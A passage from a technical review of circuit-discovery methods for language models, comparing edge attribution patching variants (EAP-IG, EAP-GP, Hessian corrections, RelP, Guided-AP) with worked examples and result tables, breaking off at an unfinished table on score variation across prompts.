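Leaving out the flat part improved the result by 11 to 17 percent. The flat part still scored far above zero, which is the score a ranking would get if its top and bottom pixels mattered equally. It seems to contain both real information and noise. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) takes a similar view of the gradients in flat regions, and shows an image for which a single gradient, taken 2 percent of the way along the path, explains the classification well.

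*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) examines why the noise doesn't average out. At a typical point on the path, the gradient was about ten times as large as the rate at which the output changed along the path, so most of the gradient pointed perpendicular to the path, towards nearby images that the classifier scores very differently. These perpendicular components would cancel over the path if their directions varied at random, but the paper found that they tend to stay correlated from one point to the next.

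Their remedy, Guided IG, also uses the model's gradients to choose its path, but in nearly the opposite way to EAP-GP. EAP-GP moves furthest in the directions with the largest effect on the output, whereas Guided IG moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, usually the lowest tenth, and leaves the others for later. This keeps the path away from large gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues regard as the source of the noise.

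Zhang and colleagues borrow the conclusion of this work but define saturation differently. *IG2* and Miglani and colleagues define it as a stretch where the output barely changes, so gradients there can still be large. Zhang and colleagues define it by gradients close to zero, which can't add much noise to a score. Miglani and colleagues advise plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along the path. Doing this for many edges in a language model would show which kind of flat stretch each edge has and how common each kind is. The plot from Zhang and colleagues covers one edge and shows the less harmful kind, where gradients are close to zero.

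### Faithfulness on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues used the same six tasks as Hanna and colleagues, with greedy selection and pruning. In their main comparison, each circuit leaves out 97.5 percent of GPT-2 Small's edges and keeps about 812.

| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI run time | Greater-than faithfulness | Greater-than run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
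| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The abstract of *EAP-GP* claims improvements of "up to 17.7%". This is the gap in percentage points between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on IOI, a 28 percent improvement relative to EAP-IG's score. The improvement brings the circuit to about the level that exact patching soon passed in the experiments of Hanna and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS in December 2025 with the same abstract, word for word, as the first preprint. The results cited here are from the preprint's tables.

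On IOI, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the size of the circuit.

| Edges kept | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 0.0% | 25.5% | 29.2% |
| 325 | 0.1% | 42.5% | 41.1% |
| 422 | 35.4% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| 520 | 53.1% | 49.7% | 59.9% |
| 617 | 50.2% | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| 715 | 47.6% | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| 812 | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |

The headline figure comes from the last row, where EAP-GP gained almost 7 points from another hundred edges and EAP-IG lost almost 4. At 617 edges the two methods were level, and at two smaller sizes EAP-IG was slightly ahead. The preprint reports a larger gap on subject–verb agreement than on IOI. With 325 edges, EAP-GP reached 36.7 percent and EAP-IG 13.8 percent, a difference of almost 23 points.

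EAP-GP beat EAP-IG in 34 of 42 comparisons across all six tasks and seven circuit sizes. Four of its eight losses were on greater-than, where both methods are close to 100 percent. The preprint also reports inconsistent results for greater-than at 812 edges. Its table of run times gives EAP-IG 97.6 percent and EAP-GP 99.8 percent, but its full table of results gives 99.45 and 98.98, which reverses the order. The difference is too small to matter much in both tables.

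Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL, which have 231,877 and 2,235,025 edges. The next table gives EAP-GP's lead over EAP-IG, in percentage points, for circuits that keep about 2.4 or 2.5 percent of the edges, which is still more than 50,000 edges in GPT-2 XL.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | +17.6 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | +11.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
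| Gender bias | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Capital–country | +2.1 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Hypernymy | +11.6 | +9.7 | +4.9 |
| Greater-than | −0.5 | +3.9 | +0.5 |

EAP-GP keeps its lead over EAP-IG on hypernymy and capital–country in all three models, and these two tasks are the best evidence that it improves on EAP-IG. Its large leads on IOI and subject–verb agreement mostly disappear in the bigger models. On subject–verb agreement, both methods score near 99 percent in those models, which leaves little room to improve. That doesn't explain the result on IOI in GPT-2 XL, where EAP-IG reaches only 81 percent, EAP-GP 83 percent, and plain EAP 82 percent.

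None of these faithfulness scores has an error bar. Without repeated runs on fresh prompts, it is hard to tell whether a lead of two or three points is real. Its consistency across circuit sizes is a little evidence that it is, but circuits of neighbouring sizes come from the same edge scores, so they aren't independent tests.

### Where the path ends

The algorithm does not guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as ending there. Each step is a gradient divided by its own length, so it has length 1. Five steps therefore cover a distance of at most 5, whether the clean and corrupted activations are 2 apart or 50.

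If the clean and corrupted activations are close together, the path overshoots. For example, if an activation is 2.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output equals the activation, the path goes from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. It then alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, however many steps follow.

This is probably relevant to Zhang and colleagues' tests with 3 to 20 steps on IOI and gender bias. Four or five steps were enough for faithful circuits, and in some cases more than five lowered the score. They say the score drops because the gradient of $D$ shrinks near the corrupted output, so dividing by its length makes the steps grow and the path oscillate. The oscillation is plausible, but the steps stay at length 1 rather than growing, when they ought to shrink. Shrinking the steps as the outputs converge, or stopping the path once the outputs match, might prevent the decline.

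Even with better step sizes, the path is steered toward the corrupted run's output, and many different activations can produce that output. The two-activation function shows how far the path can stray from the corrupted activations. In this example, the metric serves as the model's output. The path starts at $(1, 1)$, where the metric is 1, and the corrupted activations are $(0, 0)$, where the metric is 0.

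- At $(1, 1)$ the gradients are $(5, -5)$, so the first step lowers activation 1 and raises activation 2. It arrives at $(0.29, 1.71)$, which takes activation 2 further from its corrupted value.
- The metric has now overshot to about −5. The second step corrects this by lowering activation 2, and arrives at $(0.29, 0.71)$.

The metric there is −0.04, almost exactly the corrupted value, but the activations are still well short of $(0, 0)$.

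Large models also have such shortcuts. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, attacked versions of GPT-2 Small with ten normalised gradient steps on the token embeddings. The procedure is much like GradPath, except that it aims to make the predictions worse. Each embedding could move by at most a tenth of the average embedding's length. In a model not trained to resist such attacks, this raised the prediction loss by 1.64 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about five. Since a small move in a well-chosen direction can change the output a great deal, EAP-GP may match the corrupted output at a point that resembles neither prompt nor any blend of the two. Kapishnikov and colleagues worried about paths that wander like this, and offer a version of Guided IG that must return to the straight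 line at fixed points, a constraint that EAP-GP lacks.

EAP-GP can also fail at the start of the path. In the one-input ReLU network from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is flat at the clean input of 2, so the gradient of $D$ is zero there and step 3 divides zero by zero. A language model outputs thousands of logits, so its gradient is unlikely to be exactly zero. EAP-GP can also start from the clean run when the metric is KL divergence, since $D$ measures the distance to the corrupted output and isn't at its minimum there. But if the output changes little near the clean run, the direction of the first step depends on small remaining gradients, and normalisation makes that step as long as any other.

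### What the score adds up to

Guided IG keeps completeness although its path bends, because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's movement at every step and the path ends exactly at the input. EAP-GP instead averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the whole difference between the clean and the corrupted activation, even if the path covered a different distance in a different direction. Its path also doesn't end exactly at the input.

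With the two points from the example, EAP-GP's scores add up to −4 or −5 (depending on the slope used at the corner of the min function), although the metric rises by only 1 from the corrupted to the clean activations. The slopes here are unusually steep, but the failure doesn't depend on their steepness. Because its path bends, EAP-GP lacks completeness even for the edges that leave the input embeddings, where EAP-IG has it. Comparing the sum of those edges' scores with the change in the metric therefore no longer works as a simple check for sampling error.

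Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP can select good circuits even when its scores are inaccurate. But the link between score and patching effect is even weaker than for EAP-IG, because EAP-GP's path changes the activations in whatever direction moves the output. The mismatch that Wu and colleagues describe between the scoring path and the faithfulness test also remains. The case for EAP-GP therefore rests on experiments, since there is no theorem that it selects the right edges.

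### Compute and independent tests

EAP-GP took 4.7 times as long as EAP-IG on IOI, with five steps for each. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra forward and backward pass that each new point requires. That should only double the computation, as *CircuitKIT* also estimates. In the toolkit's own test on IOI, discovery and evaluation together took 87 seconds with EAP-IG and 140 with EAP-GP, so much of the difference in the original run times may come from the implementation. EAP-GP also has to compute its points one after another, since each depends on the last, while EAP-IG can process all its blends at once.

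EAP-IG could take about 23 steps in 232.5 seconds, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The extra steps might not help much on IOI, because Hanna and colleagues tried up to 50 there and found little benefit beyond the first few. If so, EAP-GP's advantage in GPT-2 Small comes from where it takes its gradients. But Hanna and colleagues' result also counts against the original diagnosis that near-zero gradients at the ends of the path waste EAP-IG's samples, because 50 steps should have made up for the wasted ones.

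Two other groups have implemented EAP-GP and got less favourable results. *CircuitKIT* compared circuits made of whole heads and MLPs on IOI, using a single random seed. When it set everything outside the circuit to zero, faithfulness was 0.88 for EAP, 0.70 for EAP-IG and 0.22 for EAP-GP. When it patched in activations instead, all three scored 1.00, and EAP-GP's circuit shared slightly more heads with the one found by hand. Zhang and colleagues used corrupted activations rather than zeros, so the low score doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests that EAP-GP's advantage depends on the test.

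Elimadi's comparison is closer to the original. It scores all 32,491 edges with 200 prompt pairs and replaces the activations on excluded edges with corrupted ones. However, its corrupted IOI prompts swap the two names instead of introducing a third. The models are two versions of GPT-2 Small that were trained further, one in the standard way and one to resist attacks. Elimadi summarises faithfulness across all circuit sizes as the area under the faithfulness curve, which would be about 10.4 for a perfect curve.

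| Model | EAP-IG on IOI | EAP-GP on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.87 | −0.97 |
| Trained against attacks | 0.60 | −0.70 |

EAP-GP also did worse on greater-than, by 0.10 and 0.56. Elimadi suspected at first that choosing the top edges might have left EAP-GP with disconnected circuits, and repeated the test with a greedy search that keeps them connected. On IOI, this improved EAP-IG by 0.81 but EAP-GP by only 0.48.

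Elimadi had no public reference code, used one path for all edges, and says that a bug in the implementation can't be ruled out. Most of the negative area comes from very small circuits, where even EAP-IG falls below the corrupted baseline. The original paper made its largest claim about circuits of 812 edges. The result is therefore weak evidence that EAP-GP fails in general, but better evidence that the published description is not enough to reproduce the gains. The original experiments remain the only support for those gains.

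## Measuring the error against exact patching, and correcting it

EAP-IG and EAP-GP take gradients at more points, and the main evidence for both is the faithfulness of the circuits they select. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang ask the narrower question of how far each estimate is from the exact effect of patching the same component, and whether the curvature of the metric can be used to correct the error. Their tests are mostly on single heads and neurons, in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

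### The error as curvature

Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change that a patch makes, and follow the metric along the straight line from the clean to the corrupted activation, $g(t) = M(a + t\delta)$. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the start, $g'(0)$. Integrating by parts gives what it leaves out:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \int_0^1 (1 - t)\,g''(t)\,dt.$$

The error is the curvature along the line, with the most weight near the clean end. If the curvature were constant, the integral would be half of $g''(0)$. In general it changes along the way, so

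$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + r.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives at the clean activation, and $\delta^\top H\delta$ equals $g''(0)$. The remainder $r$ comes from the change in curvature. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $|r| \le L\|\delta\|^3/6$. Halving $\delta$ therefore cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

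Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ from the curvature at three points on each line. The resulting bound held for 82 percent of the head-prompt pairs they tried in GPT-2 Small and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points can miss the place where the curvature changes fastest.

### A Hessian-vector product

The residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers at each position, so its Hessian has about 590,000 entries. The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes two backward passes.

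1. Compute the gradient $\nabla M(a)$ and keep the record of how the network produced it.
2. Multiply the gradient by $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to $a$. The result is $H\delta$.
3. Multiply by $\delta$ again, halve the result and add it to the attribution score.

If the remainder is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the line into $K$ equal steps and repeats the calculation at the start of each one. With $a_k = a + k\delta/K$, the estimate is

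$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\Big].$$

The bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of $K^2$. Only the patched component changes along this path, so this estimate, unlike EAP-IG's, approaches the exact patching effect with enough steps.

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term as a warning. Their reliability score compares it with the first-order estimate:

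$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 0 means the first omitted term is small. A score near 1 means the term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. The suggested fix is to correct components that score above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

### What the correction does at saturation

In the earlier two-key example, a saturated head loses almost all its attention to a token when a patch lowers that token's score by 10. Before the patch, the attention weight $p$ is 0.999. Its slope with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, and its second derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. The first-order estimate of the change in $p$ is $-0.009$, and the quadratic term adds $-0.045$.

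| Estimate | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.009 |
| One correction | −0.055 |
| Two steps | −1.540 |
| Three steps | −1.251 |
| Five steps | −0.989 |
| Ten steps | −0.960 |
| Exact patch | −0.952 |

One correction recovers less than 6 percent of the effect because the curvature at the flat end of a sigmoid is also close to zero, so it gives little information about the steep part further on. Two steps overshoot badly because the second starts where the sigmoid is bending sharply. Five steps come within 4 percent of the effect.

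The reliability score $\tilde R$ does flag this failure, since $0.045/0.009$ is about 5. But for a saturated sigmoid, the ratio of second to first derivative is close to 1 in magnitude, so $\tilde R$ is roughly half the distance that the attention score moves, regardless of the direction or how saturated the head is. If the patch raises the attention score by 10 instead, the weight can rise by only 0.0009. Attribution patching gives 0.009, $\tilde R$ is again about 5, and the corrected estimate is $-0.036$, which is further off and has the wrong sign. A high $\tilde R$ is therefore a good reason to distrust a small estimate, but it doesn't show whether the true effect is large.

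A hard ReLU plateau gives no warning that the estimate is wrong. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, moving from 2 to 0, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the clean value. The estimate and the correction are therefore both 0, and the reliability score is 0 divided by 0. Zhang and Wang define the score only for nonzero estimates, but in one of their theorems they set it to infinity when the estimate is zero. That convention would flag the component, but the one-step correction would still add zero to the estimate. Five steps give $-0.8$, against a true effect of $-1$, because the last two gradients are taken on the slope.

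At the clean run, KL divergence has zero gradient but, unlike a flat unit, nonzero curvature, so one Hessian correction recovers most of the effect in the earlier two-token example. Correcting the estimate for a flat unit requires samples from beyond the flat stretch.

### How well the score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50 percent. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40 percent of the estimates. These included 89 percent of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16 percent of all the estimates were bad, so flagging the same number at random would give a recall of 40 percent and a precision of 16 percent.

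The score is a useful filter, but it produces many false positives. It is unclear how many, because in another test on the same model the same threshold flagged only 7 percent of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by just 10 percent. Zhang and Wang don't explain the difference.

They recommend running attribution patching everywhere, computing the score, and correcting only the flagged components. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, they report that this gets 97 percent of the full improvement for 28 percent of the compute. It is hard to see where the saving comes from, because the numerator of the score is the one-step correction, so applying the correction after computing the score takes a single addition. The workflow makes more sense if the correction stage uses several steps or an exact patch.

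A good example of the error is L4H11, a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small that belongs to the manually identified IOI circuit. Averaged over 50 prompts, it ranks 7th of 144 heads by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching.

| | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The reliability score for this head is 1.32, well above the threshold, but it understates the problem. The actual error is 3.4 times the estimate, so one correction recovers less than half of what was missing. The correction is still enough to bring the head back into a circuit of 20 heads. The corrected top 20 includes all of the top 20 heads by exact effect, compared with 19 before. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changes. Its Kendall correlation with the exact ranking, which is based on how many pairs of heads are in the right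 order, goes from 0.568 to 0.567.

### Errors on 14 model-task pairs

The main experiment covers 14 combinations of model and task. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token. The reported error is the average error over the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Zhang and Wang corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names. For the greater-than and factual prompts, they replaced one token with a random one, which changes more about the prompt than a matched corruption would.

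| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
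| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

One correction lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B it removed more than half of the error, and five steps removed 82 percent. The exception is IOI in Pythia-410M, where one correction more than doubled the error, from 22.34 to 47.48 percent. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the quadratic approximation becomes inaccurate, as it does for the attention score that rises by 10. With three or more steps, the error is slightly lower than with no correction.

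The version of integrated gradients in this table moves one head at a time, so it follows the same path as the exact patch. It takes 10 backward passes per head, as does the five-step correction. Zhang and Wang compared the two on nine tasks. They were statistically tied on seven, and the five-step correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also report that, on IOI in Pythia-410M, the five-step correction had an error of 18.03 percent, against 18.47 percent for integrated gradients with 3.5 times the compute. But integrated gradients with only ten steps had an error of 17.26 percent there, so this comparison uses a setting in which extra steps had made integrated gradients less accurate.

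The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. By the identity behind integrated gradients, moving one head along its own path should give its exact patching effect, given enough samples. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, the two path methods agree with each other to within a tenth of a point, yet both miss the exact effects by about 41 percent. In Pythia-410M, they miss by about 64 percent. It seems more likely that the integrated path and the measured patch differ in some detail of the setup than that both methods skip the same narrow, steep stretches in many heads. If so, much of this error doesn't come from curvature, and no Taylor correction could remove it.

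### Does the error come from the rest of the network?

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier repairs fall short because they are local, whereas most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. For MLP neurons, they compare the second derivative of the activation function, $f''(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input, with the second derivative of the metric with respect to $z$. In three models, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Using $f''(z)$ as the correction gave errors above 750 percent, far worse than no correction.

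The comparison doesn't isolate the rest of the network, though. If $h = f(z)$ is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dh}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term is the local curvature and the second is the curvature of everything downstream. The local term contains the slope $dM/dh$, which the tested correction leaves out. That slope differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the downstream network were linear. The two findings are also hard to reconcile. If the full curvature is at least twice $f''(z)$, subtracting the smaller quantity could raise a typical error by at most about half, not to 750 percent.

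In a cleaner test from the same paper, Zhang and Wang measured the median error of attribution patching for neurons before and after the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the error was 35.2 percent before it and 4.3 percent after it, though the two samples differ in size, so the comparison is approximate. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4 and 6.2 percent. Only the neuron's own activation function lies between those two points, so most of the error for neurons appears to be local. One Hessian correction reduced the pre-activation error in Pythia-410M to 11.7 percent. Applying the activation function exactly and using a gradient only from there on, as Kramár and colleagues propose for edges into MLPs, should leave an error close to 4 percent. Likewise, in the two-key example, recomputing the softmax gives the exact answer, whereas one Hessian correction gives $-0.055$.

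Head outputs are different, because a head's output has already passed through its softmax, so any remaining curvature must lie downstream. The older repairs still helped there. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error over heads was 4.4 percent for attribution patching, 2.9 for AtP\*, 2.6 for GIM and 1.0 for the Hessian correction. The AtP\* result is uncertain because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation changes region, whereas Kramár and colleagues zero out gradients one layer at a time. These results suggest that local repairs are incomplete for head outputs, but they don't support the broader claim that local curvature is a minor source of error.

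### GIM on heads and on edges

By the top-five measure, GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks with a result. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its error was three times as large. But in the 20-prompt test, GIM lowered the median error over all heads. So even for single heads, whether GIM improves on plain attribution patching depends on which heads the measure includes.

GIM should also show some error here, because it is designed to estimate joint effects and this test patches one head at a time. Zhang and Wang accept that the result doesn't invalidate using GIM to choose edges.

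Zhang and Wang's own results for edges support the same conclusion. On the *MIB* benchmark, the five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both faithfulness measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where the area under the faithfulness curve was 3.29 for EAP-IG and 2.15 for the five-step correction. They don't compare against GIM. In the three settings where GIM results are available, the five-step correction matches GIM on IOI in GPT-2 Small and falls short of it on both Qwen-2.5 tasks, with areas of 1.76 on IOI and 1.33 on multiple choice.

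Those two areas are still well above the areas for exact edge patching. If the five-step correction did well because it approximates exact patches, it should have scored about the same as exact patching. Either the two experiments used different set-ups, or something other than accuracy on single edges improved the circuits.

### RelP: relevance rules in place of derivatives

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like GIM, RelP changes only the backward pass, so it takes no more passes than attribution patching. Both methods treat the scale in layer normalisation as constant and halve the gradient at products, which RelP does in gated MLPs. Unlike GIM, RelP also replaces the slope of an MLP's activation function with the ratio of the function's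 output to its input.

Holding the scale constant has a geometric justification when a patch replaces a whole vector. Suppose the residual stream is $(1, 0)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 1)$ on the corrupted one. Both have length 1, so rescaling to length 1 has no effect and the exact change is $(-1, 1)$. The gradient predicts $(0, 1)$, because rescaling cancels any small change along the clean vector's own direction. Holding the scale constant gives the correct prediction, $(-1, 1)$. This advantage disappears when a patch barely changes the residual stream's direction, as is the case for most patches to a single head.

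Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. The table gives the Pearson correlation for four of them, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
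| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP's gains are largest for residual streams and MLP outputs, where Nanda had found attribution patching least reliable. For attention outputs the gains are mostly small, and in GPT-2 Small RelP is slightly worse. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP is better throughout but still far from exact patching. A Pearson correlation can depend heavily on a few extreme values, so the first MLP in GPT-2 Small, which attribution patching gets badly wrong, may account for much of that model's increase from 0.20 to 0.99.

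RelP doesn't solve the zero-gradient problem for a neuron that is off on the clean prompt. GELU, a smooth version of ReLU used in GPT-2, outputs $-0.004$ for an input of $-3$ and 2.996 for an input of 3, so a patch that moves the input from $-3$ to 3 raises the output by 3.0. The slope at $-3$ is $-0.012$, which gives a gradient estimate of $-0.07$. RelP replaces this slope with the ratio of output to input, which is 0.001 at $-3$, and its estimate is 0.008. That ratio is the slope of the line from the clean point to zero, so the estimate is exact only if the corrupted input is zero. DeepLIFT uses the slope of the line from the clean point to the corrupted point, which gives the correct change of 3.0.

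Saturated attention remains a problem too. Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so the softmax keeps its ordinary gradient and the two-key example still gives $-0.009$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* later used the same method but treated the attention pattern as a constant in the backward pass. This blocks every gradient through the softmax, so queries and keys score exactly zero whether or not the head is saturated.

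The evidence favours RelP over integrated gradients for finding circuits on subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, RelP matched the faithfulness of ten-step integrated gradients on sparse autoencoder features with a fraction of the compute, and did somewhat better than it on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a larger advantage on the same task. When gradients through intermediate MLPs were also blocked, RelP found circuits with more than 80 percent faithfulness using about 100,000 edges, a tenth of the candidates, and beat EAP-IG with ten steps. RelP has not been compared directly with the Hessian correction, because Zhang and Wang left it out of their tests on the grounds that it scores components at a different level of detail.

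### When an exact patch takes less time than a correction

An exact patch takes one forward pass. Correcting one component with its own Hessian-vector product takes a forward pass and two backward passes and gives only an approximation, so the correction can save compute only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang say that they can correct every component at once by putting all the $\delta$s into one long vector, computing a single Hessian-vector product and reading off each component's part.

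But each part then includes that component's interactions with all the others. In the earlier example, the metric is the product of two activations, and both move from 1 to 0. Attribution patching gives the correct effect of $-1$ for each single patch, because the metric is linear in each activation separately. The joint product adds $0.5$ to each score for the interaction, making both $-0.5$. These scores divide the joint effect between the components, as conductance does, and no longer estimate the effect of a single patch.

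Zhang and Wang's compute figures don't show which calculation they ran. They omit integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B as infeasible, estimating that it would need about 25 GPU-days per task. Yet they report the five-step correction on that model, even though by their count it needs the same number of backward passes per head as integrated gradients. They must also have patched the heads exactly to measure any errors.

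Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured run times directly. They scored every MLP neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B (14,336 neurons per layer). The Hessian methods corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. The reported error is the total error divided by the total exact effect.

| Method | IOI error | Seconds per layer | Facts error | Seconds per layer |
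|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.32% | 18.69 | 1.76% | 18.70 |
| Five-step Hessian correction | 1.31% | 169.23 | 1.76% | 169.15 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patches on every neuron | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than running exact patching on all 14,336. In a separate test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. Even so, these results leave little practical reason to correct components one at a time with a Hessian.

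Random probes can estimate every component's own curvature with less compute. Each probe gives the components random signs, so their interactions cancel on average over many probes. The cancellation is slow when the interactions are much larger than the components' own curvature. Among all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times its own curvature, compared with 6 times in a set of 32 heads.

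### Guided-AP: learning the error from a few patches

Guided-AP, the method in the last table, assumes that estimates go wrong in similar ways, so the error in the rest can be inferred from a few exact patches. On a single prompt, it works as follows.

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their attribution scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, eight from each group, and take the median of their errors.
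3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining scores exactly.
4. Add the median error to every score that has no exact measurement.

In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time on exact patches alone. The 64 neurons need to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the shift from the neurons with the largest scores, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

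The shift improves the average score but does little to help find a hidden component, because adding the same number to every unmeasured score leaves their signed order unchanged. A neuron that scores near zero because its gradient is flat gets the same small adjustment as the thousands that really do nothing, and its chance of being among the 64 is less than half a percent. Zhang and colleagues found that both Guided-AP and simply checking the largest scores recovered nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so such misses were rare among the top neurons in these layers.

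Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, which suits components that saturate the same way on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads over 50 prompts and used each measured head's average error to correct its average score on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, the error fell by 75 percent in Qwen3-8B and 79 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose by 52 percent, which the researchers think reflects a biased choice of measurements.

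On each of the 50 prompts, Guided-AP runs exact patching only on the roughly 32 heads with the largest attribution scores. If flat gradients keep a head's score near zero on every prompt, that head never gets an exact patch, so Guided-AP has no measured error to learn from and leaves the score unchanged.

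## From noisy edge scores to unstable circuits

A circuit depends on thousands of edge scores, each averaged over a set of prompts, and a different set would give somewhat different averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) therefore treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, with the prompts as the sample. Repeating the circuit search on a new sample shows how much of the circuit depends on the choice of prompts.

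### Variation in exact and estimated scores

For GPT-2 Small on IOI and greater-than, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt, as well as its EAP score. They summarise the variation across prompts with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $\sigma$ divided by the size of the mean $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}.$$

For exact effects, this ratio is often close to 0.5, so an edge with an average effect of 0.20 has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Even a perfect estimator would show this variation, because the edge matters more to the model on some prompts than on others. For EAP scores, the ratio is often above 1.

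Zero gradients can raise the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Suppose an edge's exact effect is 0.5 on four prompts and 1.5 on four others, for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the gradient is zero on two prompts in each group, the EAP scores are four zeros, two 0.5s and two 1.5s. The mean falls to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.61, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.22. The table extends the example to other shares of zero-gradient prompts, assuming that EAP is exact on the rest.

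| Prompts with a flat gradient | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
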